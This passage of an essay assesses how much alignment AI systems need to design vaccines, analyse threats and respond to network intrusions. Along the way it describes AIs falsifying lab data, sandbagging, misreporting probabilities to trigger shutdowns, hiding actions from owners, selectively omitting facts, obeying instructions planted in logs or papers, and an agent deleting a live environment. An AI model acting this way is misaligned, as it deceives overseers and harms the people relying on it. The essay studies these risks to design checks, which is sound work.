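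This harm was accidental, but a deliberate one would have to resemble it to pass phase 3, appearing either late or only in people whom the trial did not examine separately. Longer trials and more blood samples make both accidental and deliberate harms easier to find, even if nobody suspects the designer.

### A vaccine in 100 days

Thorough testing delays vaccines. The first COVID-19 vaccine received emergency authorisation 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. By then the disease had killed 1.6 million people, according to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). CEPI, a coalition that finances vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants to have a vaccine ready for first use within 100 days of recognising a new threat.

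Faster design contributes little to this goal. CEPI estimates that if a prototype vaccine for a related virus already exists, adapting its design could take two days, so an AI that did this instantly would save two days. Most of the remaining time goes to manufacturing and testing, and CEPI concludes that the best current methods would still take 250 to 300 days if phase 3 trials had to finish first.

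CEPI's plan allows about five weeks for adapting and making the vaccine, eight for testing and one for approval. Regulators would authorise it for the people at greatest risk once it had produced an immune response, before anyone knew whether it prevented disease. The first human tests would run at the same time as the toxicity studies instead of after them. Some trials would merge their phases, and CEPI acknowledges that this removes points where developers would normally pause if something went wrong.

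In the earlier illustration, authorisation before phase 3 would let 40 harmful candidates through instead of four. To keep the risk the same, the proposing AI would have to produce harmful candidates one-tenth as often. But the plan limits the harm by vaccinating high-risk groups first and continuing to collect evidence. Waiting also does harm, so if a disease is killing thousands of people a day, it may be right to accept a weaker check.

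The AI's freedom during the outbreak also matters. Richard Hatchett, who heads CEPI, told Devex that much of the work has to happen before a new pathogen appears. An AI could design prototypes between outbreaks, when people have time for longer trials. In an emergency, it could be limited to replacing the antigen in a prototype that people have already tested, which leaves much less room for a fault than a new design does.

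Computer models could weaken the check further. CEPI suggests using them to help assess toxicity, predict which immune responses protect people, and replace some of the volunteers in a trial's comparison group. If the AI that designed the vaccine also makes those predictions, an error in its understanding of the immune system could affect both the design and the test. An AI with wrong aims could falsely report that its candidate is safe.

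### Skills that also help an attacker

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (2026), which promotes the 100-day goal, says AI speeds up the design of countermeasures but also raises biosecurity concerns. To design a vaccine, an AI has to model how a pathogen behaves and how the immune system responds, and some of that knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for this danger. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026, so that a model now reaches it only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. The old wording referred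 to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold appears harder to meet.

Anthropic places its recent models between the two thresholds. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed. It classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July, and it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model with the same misuse protections as Opus 5.

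The evidence for the upper threshold is hard to check from outside. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's finding that this later model also falls short of CB-2, and points out how much the finding depends on tests that need a lot of expert labour. One of the automated tests Anthropic has used involves designing RNA sequences. Developers of RNA vaccines need a similar skill, so a model that improves at this test may well improve at RNA vaccine design too.

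These thresholds mainly measure what a malicious person could do with a model's help, not whether the model itself has wrong aims. In its assessment of Opus 5, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from the model's own misalignment as very low, but still treated the model as able to help someone make a known weapon.

Distrust of users and distrust of the AI also call for different remedies. A developer that distrusts users can verify who they are and block dangerous requests, with exceptions for approved vaccine laboratories. These measures don't protect an approved laboratory from the AI itself, so a laboratory that distrusts the AI has to limit what the AI can make and test what it proposes. Better alignment does not remove the risk from malicious users, because an AI that faithfully serves its user will also serve a malicious one unless its developer has given it limits that users cannot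 override.

### Proposing, making and choosing

An AI that only proposes molecules depends on people to make them. Those people can refuse a design they don't understand, and the supplier screens any DNA they order. The AI's remaining way to undermine the work is to withhold its best ideas, which would be as hard to detect as leaving a software flaw out of a report.

Running an automated laboratory gives an AI much more power, because it can turn its designs into physical material before a person has looked at them. In the worst case, it could make something dangerous, either for its own ends or for a hijacker who planted instructions in a scientific paper it read. It would also produce the measurements people use to judge its vaccine candidates, and could falsify them. The laboratory's owner should therefore keep dangerous materials out of the building, require human approval for each new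 sequence, and send a sample of the candidates to another laboratory for retesting.

Trials are the strongest check on a vaccine, and an AI that only chooses which candidates enter them still decides which ones get that check. Suppose 40 candidates compete for two places in a trial, and four of them would work. If the AI picks two that won't, the trial will correctly show that both fail, but nobody will learn that four others would have worked. During a pandemic, that mistake could delay a vaccine by months. Regulators and ethics committees would still review the safety of the chosen candidates, but they don't normally ask whether a rejected one was better. The developer could reduce the risk by letting the AI rank the candidates but reserving one of the two places for a candidate that people choose without seeing the ranking.

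### Job profile

The profile assumes that people other than the designer run the full sequence of trials, that they test every batch separately, and that surveillance continues after approval. Under these conditions, an AI needs little alignment to propose molecules and a moderate amount to choose what enters trials. It needs a great deal to run an automated laboratory, unless people approve what the laboratory makes. All three jobs require more alignment if an emergency shortens the trials.

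| Factor | Proposing molecules | Running an automated laboratory | Choosing what enters trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking before use | Very good for common harm. Weak for rare or late harm, or harm to a small group. | Good if another laboratory repeats the tests. Poor if the AI supplies all the data. | Good for the chosen candidates. Very weak for the rejected ones. |
| Size and reversibility of harm | Small during early trials. Large after mass use, and nobody can undo a vaccination. | Possibly catastrophic if the AI can make a dangerous pathogen. | Mostly lost time, which can cost many lives in a pandemic. |
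| Access | Small. The AI needs data and design software. | Large. It controls equipment and materials. | Moderate. It needs confidential results and influence over the decision. |
| Time for review | Usually years, but only weeks under the 100-day plan. | Enough to approve each new sequence, at the cost of slower work. | Usually ample, but short in an outbreak. |
| Hostile input | Low to moderate. Outsiders write the papers and databases it reads. | Moderate, with much worse consequences if a hijack succeeds. | Moderate. Developers of rival candidates may supply some of the evidence. |
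| Hazardous by-products | Serious. Knowledge of pathogens and immunity can also help an attacker. | Severe. It adds physical materials and practical experience. | Some. It learns why candidates fail. |

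## Analysing threats for human decision-makers

An AI analysing threats judges who threatens whom, how and how soon. It has no access to the systems it writes about, so it can't block an attacker or shut anything down. But its assessment may go straight to the person who acts on it, whereas a vaccine candidate has to pass trials before the public receives it.

The job can still require a great deal of alignment, because the reader has powers that the AI lacks. A minister who believes a false warning may order retaliation against the wrong country. A missing warning can do as much damage by leaving people unprepared for an attack. H, the loss from a harmful output that gets through, therefore depends on what the reader can do. The reader is also often the only check on the AI's output, and a weak one. People delegate threat analysis because there is more material than they can read, so they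 can't easily check the AI's conclusions against it.

### Facts, forecasts and judgements

Suppose an AI sends a water company an assessment with three claims. Intruders used a stolen password to enter a neighbouring company's network on 3 May. They will probably try the same on the water company's network within 60 days. They work for a foreign government that wants to be able to cut off water in a crisis.

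The company can trace the claim about the password to a source, such as the neighbour's login records. It can score the forecast after 60 days, provided it would have noticed an attempt. The claim about the foreign government may never be settled, because the government will deny it and the evidence of its intentions may be in documents that no outsider will see.

The claim about which government is responsible is the hardest to check, and it may also have the largest consequences. It might lead to sanctions or worse, while the stolen password and the forecast might lead the company to change its passwords.

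### Errors in reading threat reports

Language models make many mistakes even with claims that people can trace. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 350 real reports about hacking campaigns. Earlier studies reported much better results, but they used passages of about 20 to 100 words, whereas these reports averaged about 3,000.

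The models had to identify the group responsible, when its campaign began, which software vulnerabilities it exploited and how it gained access. They found 87 to 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities, but about three in ten of those they listed were wrong. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had confidence in these answers that differed from its accuracy by 28 percentage points on average. Worked examples and extra training sometimes improved the results and sometimes made them worse.

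In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested newer models on the same collection of reports. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol found about 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the answer key, but only 6 per cent of the vulnerabilities it listed were in the key. Qian counted every vulnerability a model listed, while the key contained only the main ones. This scoring was much stricter than the earlier study's, so the low figure does not mean that models have become worse.

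Qian estimates that about 66 per cent of the wrong answers from two cheaper models were names that the report mentioned only as background, such as a flaw from an older attack. Another 20 per cent were relevant but missing from the answer key, and only 1.2 per cent had no support in the text. Other language models labelled the errors, so these shares are approximate. Still, they suggest that a reader who only checks whether each name appears in the report will miss most of the errors.

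Qian also added a false sentence to some reports, linking the incident to an unrelated vulnerability. The two cheaper models accepted the link in 96 and 100 per cent of cases, and remained confident. A person with no other source might have believed it too. But when Qian instead added a sentence stating that the vulnerability was unrelated, one model still linked the two in 27 per cent of cases. An attacker could plant false sentences, or hidden instructions, in material that an AI analyst is likely to read.

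Judging how serious a threat is may be harder than extracting names. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2026) tested eight models on rating incidents as high, medium or low. Even after training on similar incidents, the models scored only 0.40 to 0.58 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The test uses data from 2025, so newer models may do better. Experts had rated 68 per cent of the test incidents low, so a program that always answered "low" would agree with them that often but miss every serious threat.

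### The Brier score

The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. Suppose an AI gives a 90 per cent chance that attackers will target hospital A this month and a 20 per cent chance that they will target hospital B. If they target only A, the forecasts score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, for an average of 0.025. If they target B as well, the second forecast scores 0.64 and the average is 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 the AI would get by always answering 50 per cent.

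For comparison, *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a score of 0.096 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, on a set of real questions in 2024.

An AI can have a good average score and still get the most important forecast badly wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose two AIs each make 100 forecasts, judged by their Brier scores, where lower is better. The first gives 80 per cent to the correct outcome every time and scores 0.04. The second gives 90 per cent to the correct outcome 99 times, but only 5 per cent to an attack on the power grid that then happens. It scores 0.019, about twice as good, because the average gives the attack the same weight as every other question.

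That failure would not prove that the AI had hidden anything, because events with a 5 per cent chance do happen. Successful warnings can also make an AI look badly wrong. If it gives a 90 per cent chance of an attack, and the attackers give up because the hospital fixes the weakness, the forecast scores 0.81.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment objects to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It has a commercial interest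 because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also lists the problem among its own caveats and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026) points out that ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on its prediction-market questions. By 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than they would have by repeating that price. No entrant had reliably beaten it, and neither had the superforecasters. Threat analysts seldom have a market price available.

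AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Progress seems to have been fast, since Metaculus (2026) reported in February that humans were still ahead. But a forecaster who works with an AI company cautions in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that recent tournament results are more like exhibition matches than strict contests. Even so, the forecasting start-up Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

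Decision-makers often need answers to conditional questions, such as what a hacking group will do if the government imposes sanctions. If the government decides against sanctions, nobody can score the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them weaker than top superforecasters.

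### Judging who is responsible

Models seem better at explaining how an attack happened than who was behind it. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested older OpenAI models on work from a large company's threat analysts. The best model scored 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy in explaining how attacks happened, but 3.7 for describing the attackers. Broad answers are also easier than precise ones. In *AURA* (2025), GPT-4o named the right country 87 per cent of the time and the right group 63 per cent.

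Newer models' scores depend heavily on the test. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave acceptable attributions for 86 per cent of attacks on one benchmark and 33 per cent on another. The first benchmark gives credit for naming a related group, but GPT-5.4 still scored 74 per cent without that credit, so most of the difference must have another cause, perhaps harder questions on the second benchmark.

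The answer keys also only record what human analysts concluded, and attackers sometimes try to mislead those analysts. In February 2018, a cyberattack disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Features of the malware pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the attackers had forged one of these clues, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. If analysts had continued to accept the false attribution, a test based on their conclusions would have marked an AI correct for repeating it.

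*A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) warns that a wrong attribution can waste defensive effort and cause diplomatic conflict or escalation. It therefore puts avoiding false accusations ahead of naming a culprit in every case. An AI that is allowed to answer "unknown" may be a safer adviser, even though it will do worse on many tests.

### Persuasion

An AI can also influence a decision through the way it argues. In June 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly 19,000 conversations in which AI systems and people tried to change someone's mind. They found that elite debaters moved opinions on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the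 debaters did. An AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel the partner had made things up.

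The participants were online volunteers, and a security official may be harder to persuade. But the AI's advantage was only slightly smaller among better informed participants (5.4 points) than among less informed ones (7.0 points). Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but that doesn't help an official who has to decide within hours.

These AI systems had instructions to persuade, which an AI analyst would not normally have. The results show what a misaligned analyst could do, which is a reason for readers to insist on short reports whose claims they have time to check.

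### Ten facts, two warnings

An AI can mislead people without writing anything false, by leaving out a fact or putting it where few readers will notice. Chen and colleagues found many accidental omissions, and a deliberate one could look the same. One model described a hacking group called WIRTE only by its links to Hamas and a related group, while human experts also described its victims, methods and aims. A typical reviewer called such output "generally accurate but sparse".

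Suppose an electricity company gives an AI these ten facts, all true:

| What looks alarming | What looks ordinary |
|---|---|
| An engineer's account logged in from abroad at 3 a.m. | The engineer was in that country for a conference. |
| The account copied diagrams of three substations. | She is due to inspect those substations next week. |
| Last month, hackers attacked a neighbouring power company through remote-access software that this company also uses. | The company fixed the flaw in its own copy nine days before the login. |
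| Hackers had been exploiting the flaw for four days before that. | Logs from those four days show no break-in. |
| Two machines later sent data to an unfamiliar address. | The address belongs to a backup service that the company has just hired. |

One report could open with the left column, warn that hackers may be preparing to shut down the substations, and recommend cutting off all remote access. Another could open with the right column, warn only that staff abroad are causing false alarms, and recommend exempting those staff from some security checks.

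The two reports' recommendations would have very different consequences, even if both reports listed all ten facts in an appendix with accurate links to the sources. Engineers without remote access would have to drive to each substation to restore power after a storm, while fewer checks could let a thief who had an engineer's password keep using it.

Neither report needs to mention that the company could phone the engineer to ask whether she logged in. Leaving out that suggestion could do more harm than leaving out any of the ten facts.

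### Checking the adviser

Source links help readers check traceable claims, if they follow them. In Qian's study, the models' quoted evidence closely matched the report in only 24 to 40 per cent of cases. Much of the mismatch arose because the models used standard names for techniques that the reports described in ordinary words. Links also don't reveal facts that the AI left out, even when every link is accurate.

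To find omissions, someone has to look at what the AI rejected. Suppose it sets aside 10,000 reports, of which 1 per cent matter. A person who reads 300 of them at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that matters. If only one of the 10,000 matters, the chance of finding it is 3 per cent.

Analysis of competing hypotheses can work better. Intelligence analysts who use this method list every plausible explanation, note which facts count against each, and favour the one with the least against it. *Before the Action* (2026) includes it among 12 techniques that AI models can use in a test of 988 cases. In the electricity company's case, none of the ten facts rules out either explanation, so an analyst using the method would see that the company needs more evidence before it acts.

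The company could ask an AI from another developer for the second analysis. That AI should work from the original material, since anything the first AI left out would otherwise be missing from both reports. The reader also needs to compare the evidence in the two reports, or they may be persuaded by the better-written one even if its case is weaker.

Owners can test an AI on past cases whose answers they know and it does not. Famous cases are unsuitable because they may have been in its training data. Owners can also give the AI the same case twice with the countries' names swapped, to see whether it judges one country more harshly on the same evidence. These tests can reveal carelessness and consistent bias, but an AI that recognises them may pass despite these faults.

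Finally, some people need to keep analysing threats without AI. Those who only approve an AI's reports may gradually lose the skill to notice what is missing. The analysts whom Chen and colleagues surveyed needed several hours per incident, so a small team can't repeat all of the AI's work. It could pick a few incidents at random each week, plus any that might lead to drastic action, and write its own assessment of each before reading the AI's.

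### Job profile

This job depends on honesty more than any other trait. An honest analyst states what it believes, is no more confident than the evidence allows, and includes anything it knows that might change the reader's mind. Honesty does not prevent mistakes, but it is one of the few protections people have against a misleading selection of true facts.

An AI that summarises reports needs little alignment if people can still search the originals and regularly check what it rejected. An AI that makes forecasts needs to be moderately aligned, and more so where one rare event could be catastrophic. An AI that judges intent or responsibility needs to be highly aligned if people may take drastic action based on its judgement, unless an independent team reaches its own view first.

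| Factor | Summarising reports | Forecasting | Judging intent or responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking before use | Good for claims with sources. Weak for omissions. | Poor for a single forecast. Scores come later and describe the average. | Very poor. The answer may never be known. |
| Size and reversibility of harm | Usually moderate, but large if the AI hides an important report. | Large if people fail to prepare for a rare disaster. | Possibly catastrophic if a government retaliates against the wrong country. |
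| Access | Moderate. The AI reads confidential material but controls no systems. | Moderate, for the same reason. | Moderate, though it may influence very powerful people. |
| Time for review | Hours to days. | Varies. Some warnings are useless after a few hours. | Often days or longer, though a crisis may shorten it. |
| Hostile input | High. Attackers may write or alter some of the material. | High, for the same reason. | Very high. Attackers have a strong motive to plant false clues. |
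| Hazardous by-products | Some. A summary can gather scattered weaknesses in one place. | Some. A forecast can show an attacker which targets are unprepared. | Serious. The analysis may reveal secret sources and how to avoid detection. |

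## Responding to intrusions inside one's own network

Unlike an AI that analyses threats and can only advise, one that responds to intrusions may disconnect machines, lock people out or stop a service, sometimes before anyone has read its reasons. How aligned it needs to be depends mainly on which of these steps it can take without approval and how easily someone else can undo them.

### From the first alert to recovery

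At 2.10 a.m., security software at an imaginary town council warns that a program on a payroll clerk's laptop is copying passwords. The responder, whether a person or an AI, starts by gathering evidence. The laptop has been sending data to an address abroad, and someone has used the clerk's account to log in to the central server, which holds the council's housing and social care records.

The responder can now contain the intrusion in several ways, and afterwards has to repair the damage.

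| Action | What happens if the alert was false | How easily people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence by copying the laptop's memory and logs | Very little, though the copy may contain private data | No need, but someone should delete the copy |
| Isolate the laptop, so that it can reach only the security team | One clerk cannot work | Within minutes |
| Disable the clerk's account | One clerk is locked out. If other programs use the account, they fail too | Within minutes, though someone may have to rerun failed jobs |
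| Block traffic to the foreign address | The council may lose contact with a supplier | Within minutes, once someone notices |
| Shut down the central server | Most of the council's work stops | Usually within hours, but unsaved data is gone |
| Restore the server from last night's backup | Everything entered since the backup disappears | Impossible, unless someone first copied the server's current state |

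The order of the six actions matters because shutting down a machine erases its memory, which may contain the only trace of how the intruder got in. Restoring a server too early can also bring the intruder back, because the backup may contain the same back door. All six actions affect only the council's own equipment, so disabling the foreign server would be a different job with different risks.

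### Advising, asking and acting alone

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, set out ten levels of automation in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. For intrusion response, the levels in between fall into these groups:

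- **Advising (levels 2 to 4).** The computer lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one, and a person acts.
- **Acting after approval (level 5).** The computer carries out its recommendation if a person agrees.
- **Acting unless stopped (level 6).** The computer gives a person a limited time to veto the action.
- **Acting alone (levels 7 to 10).** The computer acts first. At level 7 it always tells a person afterwards, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to.

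Level 6 gives people time to veto an action, but if that time is five minutes at 2.10 a.m., when nobody is awake to use it, the AI is in effect acting alone. Levels 8 and 9 are unsuitable for an AI whose aims are in doubt, because it could keep its owner from knowing what it had done. An AI that acts alone should therefore leave a record that it cannot edit.

The three researchers also distinguished collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a system can have a different level for each. The council could let an AI collect evidence and isolate laptops on its own, but only recommend shutting down the server.

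The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a simpler scale in interim advice from August 2026. According to Heaton (2026), *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, the human can be in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, and an organisation should decide which it needs before choosing any technical controls. Most systems still have little freedom. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* describes current systems as following predefined rules and playbooks at machine speed, with more adaptive ones beginning to appear.

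### How fast intruders move

The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from the first machine they break into to a second one. It reported an average of 48 minutes for 2024 and 29 minutes for 2025, when the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated defences, so it benefits from alarming figures. A person on night duty can approve an action within 29 minutes but not within 27 seconds, so the average makes a weaker case than the fastest time for letting AI act without approval.

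Slow organisations lose far more time than that. In the attack on the Dutch disclosure institute described earlier, the response began 19 hours after detection. Someone awake with permission to isolate machines would have removed most of that delay without any autonomous AI.

Attackers' use of AI will probably increase the pressure. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC believes AI already lets attackers do in minutes the reconnaissance that used to take weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that one firm had counted 10,848 services running automated attack frameworks by November 2026. These frameworks began as legitimate security-testing tools.

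MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) objects to fighting AI with AI, and points out that attacks spread by themselves long before attackers had AI agents. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 moved between networks with no human help and reached between 3 million and 16 million computers. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry used two months earlier, so prompt patching would have done more good than a fast response. Similarly, the NCSC found in its November advice that the new frameworks mostly exploit basic weaknesses such as default or leaked passwords.

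This is a good reason to spend money on prevention first, but a weaker argument against letting an AI isolate a laptop at night. Prevention sometimes fails, and if nothing isolates the laptop, the intruder has until morning.

### When to act without approval

A simple rule compares the two ways of being wrong. Let q be the probability that an alert is real. The AI should act without approval when:

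q × loss from waiting > (1 − q) × loss from a wrong action

Rearranging gives the lowest q at which acting is worthwhile:

q > loss from a wrong action ÷ (loss from a wrong action + loss from waiting)

The loss from waiting means only the extra damage an intruder does before a person answers. The losses below are invented.

| Action | Loss from waiting, if the alert is real | Loss from acting, if it is false | Act alone when q is above |
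|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Shut down the central server | 200 | 500 | 71% |
| Cut the server off from the internet but keep it running for staff | 150 | 20 | 12% |
| Shut down the server, when a person can answer within minutes | 20 | 500 | 96% |

Even a weak suspicion is enough for the AI to act on a laptop, but it needs good evidence to act on the central server. The last two rows show how the council could avoid much of this problem. A narrower action prevents slightly less damage but does far less harm if the AI is wrong, so it makes sense on weaker evidence. Paying someone to answer the phone at night reduces the loss from waiting, which weakens the case for letting the AI shut the server down on its own.

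The rule fails if the AI proposing the action also supplies q. Suppose the evidence supports only a 10 per cent chance that the server is compromised. An AI that is trying to get it shut down, or that an intruder has hijacked, can report 75 per cent, and the rule will let it proceed. An AI protecting the intruder can report 1 per cent for the laptop and leave it connected. Nobody could show from one case that either number was a lie. Honest AIs also get q wrong, as GPT-4o's poorly calibrated confidence in the threat-report tests showed.

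The council should therefore estimate q from evidence the AI does not control. If 30 of the last 200 alerts of this type were real, q is about 15 per cent, which is high enough to justify isolating a laptop but not shutting down the server. The council could also plant decoys, which the NCSC recommends for early warning, such as a fake password file that no employee has any reason to open. If someone opens the file, that is strong evidence of an intruder and does not depend on the AI's judgement, although an intruder who recognises the decoy may open it on purpose to provoke a shutdown.

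Another weakness of the rule is that it applies to each action separately. With a threshold of 2 per cent, the AI may isolate up to 49 healthy laptops for every infected one. That is tolerable if the isolations are spread over a year. If the AI isolates 500 laptops on the same morning, the council closes, and the loss is much greater than 500 times the loss from one. A limit of, say, ten laptops an hour without approval would prevent this but would also slow the response to an attack like WannaCry, so the council has to decide which failure worries it more.

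The rule also should not govern actions that could kill someone. If shutting down the server might leave an ambulance crew without an address, the council needs a limit on the worst possible harm, whatever the value of q.

### The NCSC's five factors

In September 2026 the NCSC published its own method for judging such actions in *One does not simply defend agentically*. In it, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones.

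Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while a defender's often gets none. If nothing happens the night after a new firewall rule is added, the rule may have stopped an intruder, or there may have been no intruder. A failed defence can also break the systems it was meant to protect, whereas an attacker loses little when an attack fails. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

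This makes it hard to measure c, the share of harmful actions that checks catch. Without knowing whether an action helped, nobody can tell how often the AI chose badly or whether it did so deliberately.

The NCSC's framework rates the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table gives illustrative ratings for two of the council's actions on these five criteria, using each word in its ordinary meaning.

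| Factor | Isolating a laptop | Shutting down the central server |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One machine | Every department |
| Impact | A clerk stops work | Most services stop |
| Criticality | Low, unless the laptop controls something important | High, because care staff rely on the records |
| Predictability | Good | Poor, since nobody may know every program that uses the server |
| Reversibility | Minutes | Hours, with some data lost |

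According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC advises defenders to find and automate the lowest-risk actions, which often involve giving a person advice without changing the system.

Predictability may be the hardest factor to rate. Suppose an AI could close a route into the network that nobody seems to use. A month of traffic logs may show no connections even if the accounts department uses the route once a year. The NCSC wants research into how to prove that an action is as safe as it looks, for instance by having an AI examine a program and establish every network connection the program could make. People could check such a proof without trusting the AI that produced it. In September the NCSC said it would soon publish a "problem book" of research questions called *AI for Cyber Defence*. Chismon acknowledged that the problem of making autonomous defence safe enough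 to use is still unsolved.

None of the five factors directly concerns hostile input, which matters a great deal here. Isolating a laptop is much less predictable when an intruder has manipulated the AI into choosing that laptop than when an honest AI chooses it for good reasons.

### Five Eyes guidance and the Cyber Shield

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) are even more cautious. In their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), they tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Taken literally, this would rule out most of an intrusion responder's work, which requires access to sensitive data and control over other people's accounts.

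A companion guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), is more permissive. It accepts autonomous actions that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. It calls for human approval for high-impact or "state-changing" actions, and for irreversible ones such as restoring a system. Isolating a laptop is narrow and reversible, but it also changes the state of the network, so each organisation has to decide which rule applies.

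The Five Eyes agencies' general advice that an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person also fits intrusions badly. Stopping is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but during an intrusion it leaves the intruder free to continue. The owner therefore needs to choose a safe fallback in advance, such as isolating a laptop but leaving a server alone.

The same agencies suggest that several agents could approve actions with moderate stakes, and that high-stakes actions should also need a human's approval. As with code reviewers, using several agents helps much less if they are all copies of one model.

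While it urges caution, the NCSC is also working with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on the Cyber Shield, a national defence system that will rely on AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against threats in real time. The agents would work under the authority of the organisations that own the systems, according to CPO Magazine, and the plans include blocking known malicious domains and networks across the country. Blocking a domain is a small, reversible action when one council does it, but a mistaken national block could cut thousands of organisations off from the same supplier at once.

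Opinion in the security industry is divided, and many of the commentators sell security products. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout argues that defenders working at human speed will struggle against autonomous attacks, but he accepts that the wrong defensive action can disrupt a hospital or factory as much as an attack would.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks the NCSC exaggerates the attackers' advantage. In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, he notes that a careless AI agent can expose an attacker to arrest, while an engineer whose agent breaks the network faces at worst a lawsuit or discipline. He recommends approving classes of low-risk actions in advance and testing that each one can be reversed. This seems the most practical answer to the approval problem, because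 people can decide carefully before an intrusion begins. But it works only for actions they have foreseen, and an intruder can study the list of approved actions.

### Two outages without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for its security software. By Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the machines that had already crashed, and people had to repair many of them by hand.

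The outage involved neither an attacker nor an autonomous AI. It shows how much harm defensive software can do when it has deep access to many machines and changes them all at once. It also shows that reversing an action does not necessarily reverse its effects. Even a well-aligned AI responder with the same access could do as much damage through a single mistake.

An AI agent was involved in a smaller outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing Amazon employees, that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent decided to delete the environment and rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

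Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. It blamed user error, saying that an engineer's account had wider permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. It added that the incident affected only one service, which customers use to examine their costs, in one region of China.

Amazon is probably right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, but the agent's choice still matters. Deleting and rebuilding is a drastic way to fix a problem, and a person with the same permissions might have hesitated. Both accounts support withholding the power to delete from an agent that does not need it.

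### Turning the responder against its owner

Intruders write part of the logs that a responder reads, and can use file names, login names or web requests to try to:

- persuade the AI to ignore the intrusion
- make it act against its owner, for example by shutting down a healthy server
- have it destroy evidence or open another way in.

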